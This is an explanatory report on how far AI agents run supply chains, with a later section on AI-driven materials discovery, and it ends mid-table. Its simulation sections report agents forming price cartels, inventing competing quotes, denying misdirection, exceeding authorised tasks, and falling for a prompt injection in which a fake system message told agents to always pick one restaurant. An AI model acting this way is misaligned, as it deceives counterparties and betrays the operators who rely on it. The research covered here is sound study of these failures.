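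C.H. Robinson also analysed truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average and had 7% better on-time pickup. The company reports these relationships as statistically significant, but the analysis does not seem to have been a controlled trial, so it may not show that the AI caused the differences. If simpler orders were more likely to go to the software, they might have moved faster anyway. The two agents process orders and set appointments, and neither changes the route of a delayed shipment.

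The newest part of the system, the Lean AI Engineer, analyzes a customer's whole transport network and suggests improvements. In one of Kass's examples, a customer sends three small shipments to the same destination every week, and the Engineer suggests combining them into one full truck. In another, it suggests rail for part of a long truck journey. An early customer learned that a fixed weekly schedule would reduce its loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year. Changes like these can be worth more than rescuing a late container, but they alter the plan for future shipments, and the customer has time to consider them. They are therefore poor evidence of what software does alone when a ship is already late.

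### Faster answers at Coca-Cola

Matt Elenjickal, chief executive of the shipment-tracking software company FourKites, claims in Logistics Viewpoints' *The AI-Powered Operating Layer Has Arrived* that AI agents can act on live data without waiting for a person to click "approve". In one of his examples, an agent detects a late delivery, recalculates the unloading dock's schedule and notifies the warehouse team.

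The named customers use the agents for narrower work. At Coca-Cola, an agent that monitors shipments cut the time to answer "where's my truck?" from 90 minutes to seconds. At US Cold Storage, which runs refrigerated warehouses, another agent manages appointments with customers and suppliers and halves the team's workload. A third reads shipping documents and creates tracking records. These are Elenjickal's own figures, and he gives no case of an agent rerouting goods.

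An agent that schedules a dock may give a truck's slot to another truck because the first is expected to be late. If the first truck arrives on time, its driver has to wait and someone may have to pay for the delay. But the warehouse can usually repair the mistake the same day, and the goods stay on the route that people chose. This probably explains why firms have been quicker to hand over dock schedules than the choice of port. Elenjickal writes that agents became viable for everyday operations only "in the past few months".

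### The ship that reroutes itself

The software in this section belongs to shippers, logistics companies and their suppliers. It can reroute goods by booking the next containers on a different sailing, sending a carrier a request to unload at another port, or moving a truck appointment once the ship's new arrival date is known. It cannot change the ship's course, which is under the master's authority and also depends on where the operator sends the ship. Trade articles sometimes describe ships that change course by themselves when a port closes, but this software could not do that.

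No deployment described here includes a documented case of a ship choosing its own diversion. The 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz would have been a hard test of how far software can manage a diversion, because a closed sea lane leaves many shippers competing for the same alternatives at once. Neither C.H. Robinson's announcement of the 92% figure nor Kass's article mentions the disruption, so they offer no evidence that AI chose any of the diversions or rebooked the affected cargo without a person's approval.

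### Why Mercury keeps people in charge of flight delays

Mercury ships temperature-controlled medical devices, diagnostic kits and biological samples. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that he has no plans to use AI autonomously for problems that involve many parties and complex judgements. "I can't see that in the near future," he said.

His example is a delayed flight for a shipment from Boston to London. Someone has to find other carriers, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and notify the recipient. Individually, several of these tasks look much like what agents already do elsewhere, and an agent can request a quotation or send a notice in seconds. Combining them is harder. A later flight may be cheaper but leave too little time before the samples warm up, and an earlier one may land before the customs broker has corrected the documents. The person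 in charge has to know which risk the customer would prefer to take.

Medow has also seen a system fail. Mercury built an internal chatbot to answer its coordinators' questions, and the first version drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. It became reliable only after Mercury disconnected it from the company's wider data and rebuilt the training set from verified, current documents. A coordinator can still catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent with authority to rebook the flight could send the samples out under an expired procedure.

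One executive's caution does not show that the technology cannot do the job, and a company that carries biological samples has more to lose from a bad reroute than one that carries bottled drinks. Two software suppliers quoted in the same article disagree about what the obstacle is. David Vallejo, who heads digital supply chain at SAP, thinks the technology is probably more mature than customers' willingness to trust it. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, which also makes supply-chain software, sees limits in the technology itself. He says that software can reliably automate structured work such as loading and routing trucks, but that agents struggle when conditions depart from what their designers expected, and that "it's still early days for those reasoning algorithms."

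Burchett's account deserves more weight, because a vendor gains nothing by admitting a weakness in its own kind of product. It is also more relevant to rerouting, which is needed when conditions have departed from the plan. Vallejo's account is more convenient for a seller, because it treats the customer's hesitation as the problem. The two views may both be partly right, and they lead to much the same practice today. Vallejo says that businesses still want a person involved, mainly to give approval, when a decision affects several companies and commitments to customers, and that many lower-impact decisions can run without anyone. By that standard, the software could rearrange the paint factory's unloading dock on its own, while a planner would approve the switch to another port.

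The risk of penalties also makes firms cautious. Brad Forester, whose firm JBF Consulting advises manufacturers and logistics companies on AI, told TechTarget that a mistake can leave shelves empty and that missed shipment agreements can bring financial penalties. A firm that lets software choose the route saves staff time but takes on those risks.

### What the surveys measure

Several firms have published surveys that seem to show how common autonomous supply chains are. The 16% median in the first section comes from Accenture's survey. Other figures come from RELEX, which makes planning software for retailers and manufacturers; Blue Yonder; the research firm HFS with the outsourcing company Genpact; and Gartner.

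| Publisher | Figure | What it measures | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 16% median autonomy | Executives' own rating of their firm's activities | Consulting and technology projects |
| RELEX | 10% would trust AI to decide alone; 54% prefer recommendations | Attitudes | Planning software |
| Blue Yonder | 8% use agentic AI | Reported use | Supply-chain software |
| HFS and Genpact | 13% have deployed | Reported deployment | Research; outsourcing and technology services |
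| Gartner | 17% are redesigning processes | Reported change in how the firm works | Research and advice |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. Accenture's figure is a score on a scale, so a median of 16% does not mean that 16% of firms are autonomous. RELEX's 10% describes what people would accept, and someone who trusts AI to decide alone may work for a firm that has never installed it. Blue Yonder and HFS with Genpact come closest to asking what firms do, but a company that uses one agent to read invoices can count as a user alongside one that runs its whole transport operation with agents. Gartner's 17% concerns the redesign of processes, and a firm may redesign its work around AI and still require a person's approval at every important step.

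Even within one survey, figures for AI use can vary widely depending on the question. Elenjickal cites McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function but only about 6% were capturing meaningful value across the whole enterprise. An article could quote either number as "AI adoption".

Attitudes also change quickly, so survey answers can go out of date. Two years ago Gael De Martelaere, chief procurement officer of the chemicals maker Hexion, did not trust AI to do things right. He now believes that businesses that wait for full vetting will fall behind. But Hexion's plans cover six uses of AI in procurement, including one that draws on news and market reports to speed up purchasing decisions. Greater trust in AI for buying chemicals may not extend to transporting them.

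Most of these publishers also have something to sell to the firms that score badly. Either a low or a high figure can help them sell, since a low one suggests that a customer needs help and a high one suggests that its competitors have already bought. This interest may affect which questions a publisher asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though it does not make the numbers false. RELEX, for example, reported that most respondents did not choose full autonomy, which does little to promote it. Thomas O'Connor, a Gartner vice-president quoted by Computer Weekly, thinks that firms are often unclear about what they mean by AI. He places the technology at the "peak of inflated expectations" and says that senior management is pressing technology leaders to deploy it. A manager under that pressure might well describe an ordinary rule-based alert as an agent in a survey.

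None of the percentages in the table counts shipments, so they cannot show how many goods changed route without a person's approval, even if every respondent answered accurately.

### Gartner's 60%

Gartner's forecast for 2031, that companies will resolve 60% of disruptions without people, is at least about disruptions. But like C.H. Robinson's 92%, it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one disruption. A truck arriving forty minutes late and a port closing for a month could each count once.

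Suppose a firm has 100 disruptions in a year, of which 70 are missed appointments and late documents, 25 are delays that require another carrier, and 5 are closures that force it to divert cargo to another port. Software that resolves 60 of the 70 small ones would bring the firm to Gartner's figure of 60%, and people could still make all 30 of the harder decisions. In that case, the forecast would fit Gartner's advice to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now, and would modestly extend what C.H. Robinson and FourKites already report for pickups and dock appointments. The same 60% would be a much bigger step if it included the port closures, because a single wrong diversion can cost more than a year of missed appointments.

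## How well do AI agents run a supply chain in tests, and how do they fail?

Company figures rarely show what AI agents do when nobody steps in. Researchers can study this in simulations by putting the same agents through the same weeks of trade many times and comparing the results. One of the most thorough simulation studies covers ordering goods rather than routing them. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents all four roles in the Beer Game.

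### How the game works

A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys it from a distributor, who buys it from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1.00 a week for every case a buyer has ordered from them but not received. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer then spends two weeks in transit. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer knows how much customers are buying. In the standard version of the game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight cases a week after that.

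The delays make the game hard. When demand doubles, the retailer runs short and orders extra. A week later the shelves are still empty because the beer is in transit, and a retailer who forgets this orders extra again. The wholesaler sees orders rise much more than customer demand did, and places an even bigger order. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. The paint factory would make the same mistake if it forgot the solvent on the delayed ship and bought a second shipload.

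In the AI version, each agent reads a short text listing its stock, its unfilled orders, its customer's latest order and its own last order, then replies with a number. The agents don't use a solver, unlike the language model in Microsoft's system.

### Did the agents beat people?

Long and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students from 12 cohorts. They cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers played the game about equally well. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost over 30 games was about 80% lower than the students'.

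The 80% comes from 20-week games, in which the agents averaged $652 and the student teams averaged $3,207. The main text lists the model as Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, but the appendix lists an older one, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, for the same result.

The student average is also a poor guide to a typical team, because the 11 results behind it range from $695.50 to $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735. The average excludes a twelfth team that ran up $208,920, which made it harder for the agents to beat. The best agents still had lower average costs than any of the 11 teams, and 62% lower than the median team. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged $2,142 without any help. That is a third below the student average, but seven of the 11 teams did better. The study does not compare the agents with conventional replenishment software, which is what they would replace in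 many firms.

Newer models did far better than older ones. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with the smaller Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

The information agents received also affected their results, and more was not always better. When the researchers gave every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 38% for GPT-4o mini. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its fluctuations cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone.

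The researchers also reworded the goal, from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the two specific costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. But in the 20-week games reported in the appendix, the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's average cost by 22% and that of the small Qwen model by 70%, although Long and colleagues call the effect on more advanced models negligible. A firm that changes a sentence in an agent's instructions, or moves the agent to a new model, would therefore have to test it again.

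### Thirty identical games

Average performance is a poor guide to how a firm will do in a single year, so Long and colleagues ran each model through 30 games of 25 weeks with the same rules, instructions and customer demand. The last column of the table shows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model, without remedies | Mean cost | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
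|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The study's text gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, but its table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick, which matches that model's mean and standard deviation. For both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst game cost more than twice the model's average.

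Student results varied even more. In the 25-week games, one team finished at $1,582.50 and another at $14,755, and the researchers excluded a third that finished at $79,878.50. But the student teams were made up of different people, and a firm can learn which of its planners to trust. The agents in each row of the table were the same model with the same instructions, so a good result in one game did not guarantee another in the next.

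### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues found that these differences between runs grew along the supply chain. In a given week the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every game, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week at the same stage. The researchers call this agent bullwhip, and they measure it with a ratio of variances:

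ratio for stage *k* in week *t* = Var(orders of stage *k*) ÷ Var(orders of stage *k* − 1)

Stage *k* − 1 is the customer of stage *k*, and the variance is calculated for the same week across repeated games. A ratio above 1 means orders become less predictable as they move up the chain. The ordinary bullwhip measure uses the variance across the weeks of a single game, so it cannot show whether the agents would act the same way a second time.

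In an invented example, the variance of orders in week 15 is 4 for the retailer, 12 for the wholesaler and 36 for the distributor. The ratio at each step is 3, so the variance rises ninefold from retailer to distributor. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises only threefold. The retailer's orders typically differ from their average by two cases of beer, and the distributor's by six.

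To remove the variation that comes from customers, the researchers ran more games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, most of all upstream and late in the game, so the agents must have created that variation themselves.

The study also includes a proof that even slight inconsistency grows in a simplified supply chain. Each stage forecasts demand from past orders, giving the latest one a weight of λ, and aims to have θ weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. The proof sets a floor under the variance that comes from the agents' own decisions, and at each stage upstream this floor rises by a factor of

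Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ).

With a target of three weeks and a weight of 0.2 on the latest order, Γ is 2.6, so the floor rises almost eighteenfold over the three steps from retailer to factory. The simplified model lets a stage place negative orders, which a real firm could do only by sending goods back. The researchers do not claim that language models follow such a formula, but the proof explains why an error too small to notice at the retailer can be large at the factory.

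### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100, but the orders still varied widely from game to game. Using the median answer instead made little difference.

Voting can cancel out random errors, but it cannot make up for the models' lack of a sound ordering rule. The models overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked beer that was already on its way. If a model is about equally likely to order 8 cases or 20, the vote may favour 8 in one game and 20 in the next, even with 100 answers. Any variation that remains after the vote still grows as orders move up the supply chain.

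If a firm checks an agent by running it several times and looking for agreement, it would learn only which answer the model tends to give, and that answer may be wrong.

### A spending cap and further training

Two other remedies worked. The simpler one limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, so an agent that ran out of beer could no longer respond with a huge order. In the 20-week games, the limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model, which already did well.

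The researchers also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game with reinforcement learning. They ran a group of complete games, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. They then repeated the process with the adjusted model. Customer demand was random in the training games, but the final test used the standard pattern, in which demand rises from four cases to eight.

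The table compares the remedies in the 25-week games. The cost figures for the spending cap are calculated from the percentage reductions in the study.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Training saved the most money, but the cap on order size made the results just as consistent at almost no cost. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly more. In the solvent example, a cap on freight spending pushed the agent towards the more expensive option, because most of the cost came from the stopped production line. The cap works better in the Beer Game because it directly limits order size, which is what goes wrong there.

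A real firm would find the cap harder to set because it has to guess total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance and could double. They point out that a loose cap offers little protection, while a tight one stops the agent from responding to a real shortage.

The training succeeded when one shared model learned from all four roles. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information. But in the version with the best results, the score for each order also depended on that agent's own later costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from sharing one model. Either way, using this training would require a retailer, a wholesaler and a manufacturer to pool records that they normally keep from one another.

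The Beer Game has no ports, carriers or customs, and each player has one product and one supplier, so it does not test whether an agent would choose a good route. The models tested are also small and date from 2025 or earlier. Larger, newer models might order more steadily, but Long and colleagues did not test any. The game is most relevant to rerouting because it involves delays. An agent that books a replacement shipment also has to wait for the result, and it can make the paint factory's problem worse by acting again before the first booking has had time to work.

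### A shop in Anthropic's office

The players in the Beer Game never lie to each other, haggle or go bankrupt. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test with real goods and customers, in which an agent called Claudius, built on the company's Claude model, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell heavy metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not use Claudius to run vending machines.

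The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Newer models helped, but so did ordinary procedures. The staff had Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, and software showed it what each item had cost. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic never gave the agent a way to pay suppliers, so a person checked each purchase before it went through. The better results therefore come from an agent that needed human approval for each purchase.

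Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund gives up the whole price, so customers may have received the same generosity in another form. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. A logistics firm that used one agent to approve another's bookings could expect the same problem unless the approving agent worked from different rules or data.

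Some of the worst errors looked like normal business. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. In another case, when employees were voting on a name for the chief-executive agent, one claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius believed the claim and ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. If an agent that handles freight were as easily convinced, an outsider could redirect a shipment just by posing as a manager in an email.

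Anthropic had not added new defences against such tricks, and its employees were trying to cause trouble. Wall Street Journal reporters then tried the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### A simulated year of vending

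Andon Labs, the company that built the shop's equipment with Anthropic, also tests agents in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation, in which an agent stocks a vending machine, sets prices and pays daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

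The current version lasts a simulated year and is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries among the additions. Suppliers can also go out of business, so an agent needs an alternative. These problems are closer to a supply disruption than anything in the Beer Game, although the agent buys snacks and does not choose shipping routes.

Scores on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each agent starts with $500, have risen quickly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average final balance of just over $8,000. GPT-6 Astra is now first with $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182, each averaged over five runs. The spread is $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. If these are standard deviations, they are about 7% and 19% of the averages. If they are standard errors, the variation between runs is more than twice as large.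 Five runs would probably miss a failure that happens once in 50 runs.

Suppliers can exploit an agent that trusts them too much. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, said GPT-5.1, an older model, was too trusting of its suppliers. It once paid a supplier before settling what it was buying, and the supplier had closed. It also paid $2.40 a can for soda and $6 for energy drinks. A freight agent with the same habit might pay a carrier that has no truck.

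Success in a simulated business has not carried over easily to a real one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and try to earn money from real customers. A service for same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and one called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. These losses are a reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of profit, but they do not contradict the leaderboard, because finding customers for a new business is a different skill from restocking a machine.

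### The first offer wins

An agent that reroutes a shipment has to compare offers from carriers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents compare offers in a market built by Microsoft researchers. Some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

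When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was.

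Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60–100% of cases and rarely accepting the third. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. This need not be irrational, because the customer would have gained nothing by waiting if the offers were equally good. The businesses were identical in a related test of the order of search results. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that the same tendency helps to explain the losses from longer lists, where early offers were often poor.

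For freight, this problem is fairly simple to fix. Ordinary code can collect the carriers' quotes until a deadline and pass them all to a solver, which compares them regardless of which came first. The language model would only read the emails. If it also chose the carrier, as the agents in Microsoft's market chose restaurants, a carrier could win the job at a high price by replying within seconds.

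Some of the simulated businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents by inventing awards or customer reviews, or by warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI in ordinary text. For example, one business description contained a fake system message with an instruction to always choose that restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but with the strongest injection the dishonest restaurant received an average of 1.6 out of three payments. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and after an injection they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can also adapt their messages.

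In the system described earlier that searches for outside carriers, a false description would lead only to a wasted request for a quotation. The risk is much greater if the agent that reads the description can also book and pay.

### Cartels and broken promises

The agents were sometimes dishonest themselves. In a competition between vending agents, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In a more recent competition, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices once they knew their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

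Andon Labs has found large differences between models from the same company. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and that testers found no deception by it, but that it earned less. Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

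Opus 4.8 earned less, but a comparison of a few models can't show whether honesty was the reason, because they differ in many other ways. The scoring rewards dishonesty that makes money, because it counts only an agent's final balance. A freight agent judged only on lowering the transport bill has a similar incentive to invent a competing quote, and the carrier may hold the firm to whatever its agent wrote. In other tests in 2026, AI agents sometimes went beyond the tasks and systems their operators had authorised.

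### Could every system choose the same port?

When a port closes, many firms look for an alternative at once. If their software uses the same map, the same waiting times and a similar cost formula, it may send them all to the same alternative port. Together they could block that port, even if each choice would be correct for a single firm.

The solvent example shows how this might happen. Landing the containers at the other port costs the factory $46,000 if there is no further delay, compared with $200,000 for waiting and $70,000 for air freight. If 30 firms in the same position each divert 40 containers, and the port can clear 200 extra containers a day, the 1,200 containers take six days to clear and the average wait is about three days. At $40,000 for each day of stopped production, the average cost rises to about $166,000, and air freight would have been cheaper for all but the first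 few firms in the queue. The last firm pays $286,000, compared with $200,000 if it had left its containers on the ship.

The firms' solvers would not prevent this, because each checks only its own 40 containers against the port's capacity limit, and those fit easily. The published waiting time would also help little, because it rises only after the containers start arriving, when it is too late to reroute them. Firms that have not yet committed their cargo may then all move to a third port and crowd it.

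The evidence reviewed here includes no measured case of AI systems causing congestion at an alternative port, so the effect is still theoretical. The Beer Game cannot show it because each player has only one supplier. In Microsoft's market, the researchers gave every customer a different order so that an offer made for one would not suit another, which leaves little room for crowding. The companies that report large numbers of automated shipments have not published the routes their software chose during a port closure.

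Human planners can also crowd a port, since they read the same news and often call the same carriers. Software could make the crowding worse because it reacts within minutes and many firms may buy it from the same few vendors. But differences in firms' contracts and cargo reduce crowding, as do freight rates, which rise as space runs out and push some firms towards other routes. The differences between runs that caused so much trouble in the Beer Game might also reduce crowding, by leading some agents to pick a different port.

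It would be better for a port to have shippers reserve a slot before they divert than to rely on inconsistency. The shippers' software could then detect that the port was filling up while other routes were still open.

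## How does AI search for a substitute material?

If a regulator banned the paint factory's solvent, or its only producer closed, rerouting would not help. The factory would have to search for a new material unless it already had an approved alternate. AI systems for this search start with a very large number of candidates and narrow them down with increasingly slow and expensive checks, until chemists make and test the last few.

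### From requirements to samples

People begin by stating the required properties. The paint solvent, for example, has to dissolve the resin, evaporate at the right speed and not catch fire too easily. Software then generates candidates. A surrogate model, which is a fast learned model used in place of a slow calculation or experiment, estimates their properties. A physics simulation checks the best candidates, and chemists make and test a few of those that pass.

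For crystals, the simulation is usually density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. *Machine Learning-Driven Materials Discovery* (Nematov and Hojamberdiev, 2025) describes such simulations as accurate but too slow for large searches. A surrogate model learns from earlier simulations or measurements. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) uses CHGNet, a surrogate that estimates a crystal's energy within seconds. *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for solvents that estimated a "greenness" score for over 10,000 of them and identified replacements for 29 hazardous ones, including benzene.

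An invented example shows why the later checks are necessary. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate solvents would work, and the surrogate passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. It then passes 90 good candidates and 999 bad ones, so only about 8% of those it passes would work. It also discards ten good solvents that nobody will look at again.

People choose the targets at the start of the search and decide how much of one property to give up for another. At the end, they pick which of the remaining candidates to make. A chemist may well prefer the third candidate on the list because its ingredients are already in the storeroom.

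### Swapping elements in a known crystal

Chemists have long looked for new compounds by replacing one element in a known crystal with a similar one. Hautier, Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *Data Mined Ionic Substitutions for the Discovery of New Compounds*, turned this habit into a probability model. They trained it on a database of experimental crystal structures to estimate how likely two ions (charged atoms) are to replace each other without changing the structure. In symbols:

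p(X, X′) ≈ exp( Σ λᵢ fᵢ(X, X′) ) ÷ Z

X and X′ are the lists of ions in the two compounds. Each fᵢ is 1 if a particular swap occurs, such as strontium for calcium, and 0 otherwise. The weight λᵢ is higher for swaps that are common in known crystals, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the model, a swap whose weight is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable, all else being equal.

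Starting from calcium titanate (CaTiO₃), for example, the method can propose SrTiO₃ by replacing the calcium, or SrZrO₃ by replacing the titanium as well. *Computational and experimental investigation of unreported transition metal selenides and sulphides* (2015) used the probabilities as a first filter and kept the hundred most likely structures. But a probable swap can still fail. *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) lists charge balance, atomic size, electronic effects and how each atom tends to bond with its neighbours among the factors that determine whether a candidate is viable.

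The model also favours swaps that chemists have often made before. *Monolayer Two-dimensional Materials Database (ML2DDB) and Applications* (2025) adjusted the probabilities to allow rarer combinations, but the method can still only put new elements into an existing arrangement of atoms.

### Generating a crystal from noise

A generative model can propose the arrangement as well. The best-known example here is MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023), in *MatterGen*, trained it on 607,684 crystal structures. During training, software gradually scrambles each crystal's elements, atomic positions and repeating cell, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. To generate a new crystal, the model starts from a random structure and removes the noise step by step. For the atomic positions, each step has this form:

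xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + (σₜ² − σₜ₋₁²) · s(xₜ, t) + √(σₜ² − σₜ₋₁²) · z

Here xₜ is the set of positions with noise level σₜ, and s is the network's estimate of the direction that leads to a more realistic crystal. The last term adds a little new random noise, z, so the same model can produce many different crystals.

Zeni and colleagues then steered MatterGen towards chosen properties by training small additional modules on labelled examples. In a search for crystals that strongly resist compression, they had only 5,000 labelled examples. With a limit of 500 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 277 suitable structures, compared with 149 from screening known materials. Starting from a property is attractive for substitution because a firm usually knows which property it needs before it knows which material has it.

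### Searching for a better mixture

The paint factory might be able to replace its solvent with a blend of three others that it can already buy, rather than with a new molecule. It would then need to find the right proportions with as few laboratory tests as possible. Bayesian optimisation suits this kind of search.

It often uses a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives both a predicted result and an uncertainty for every untested blend. A formula known as an acquisition function then picks the next blend to test. As Mannan and colleagues explain, it balances exploring uncertain regions against staying close to blends that are known to work. One common version is:

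a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

For blend x, μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the search favours uncertain blends. Suppose the model predicts a paint-quality score of 80 for blend A, with an uncertainty of 2, and 74 for blend B, with an uncertainty of 8. With κ at 2, A gets 80 + 2 × 2 = 84 and B gets 74 + 2 × 8 = 90, so the chemist tests B next, even though A has the higher predicted score. The chemist then adds the result to the model's data, which reduces the uncertainty of its predictions for similar blends.

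People choose the ingredients, the permitted proportions and how each blend is scored. The software cannot suggest a solvent that isn't on their list. This limit helps a firm that needs a substitute quickly, because every blend the software proposes uses ingredients that already have a supplier.

### What "stable" means

Most searches for new crystals test whether a candidate is stable or would tend to break down into other materials. The usual measure is the energy above the convex hull, which is the difference in energy between the candidate and the lowest-energy combination of competing materials with the same overall composition. On a graph of energy against composition, the hull is the line that joins the lowest points.

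Suppose two elements, A and B, each have an energy of zero, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate A₃B could break down into one unit of AB and two atoms of A. Half the atoms in that mixture are at −1.0 eV and half are at zero, so the mixture averages −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives the candidate an energy of −0.42 eV per atom, it lies 0.08 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by breaking down. At −0.55 eV per atom, it would lie below the existing hull and count as stable.

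Researchers use different thresholds for stability. Zeni and colleagues call a crystal stable if it is less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so the candidate at −0.42 would pass. Szymanski and Bartel require it to lie on or below the hull. Whether a crystal counts as stable also depends on which competing materials are in the database. Of 1,024 crystals that MatterGen generated, 13% lay below the hull of one public database, but only 3% did when Zeni and colleagues added more known materials.

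A candidate slightly above the hull can still be worth making. Diamond is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. A compound that is calculated to be stable but cannot be made is a more serious problem for a firm. The hull compares energies and does not show how to make the compound, so every mixture that chemists heat may turn into something else. Szymanski and Bartel note that even crystals on the hull can be hard to make.

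A stable compound can still lack the properties needed for its intended use. Zeni and colleagues point out that a permanent magnet needs the right magnetic order and has to stay magnetic at its working temperature, but their search for strong magnets tested neither. For solvents and other molecules, search software uses different checks, such as a score for how easy a molecule is to make.

### Do generative models beat simple swaps?

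Szymanski and Bartel compared four generative models with element swapping, which they call ion exchange, and with random combinations of elements in known structures. They used DFT to check the stability of 500 crystals from each method, all absent from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. They also ran DFT on 300 crystals from each method that CHGNet had already rated as stable.

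| Method | Stable | Stable among those CHGNet passed | New structural framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0% |
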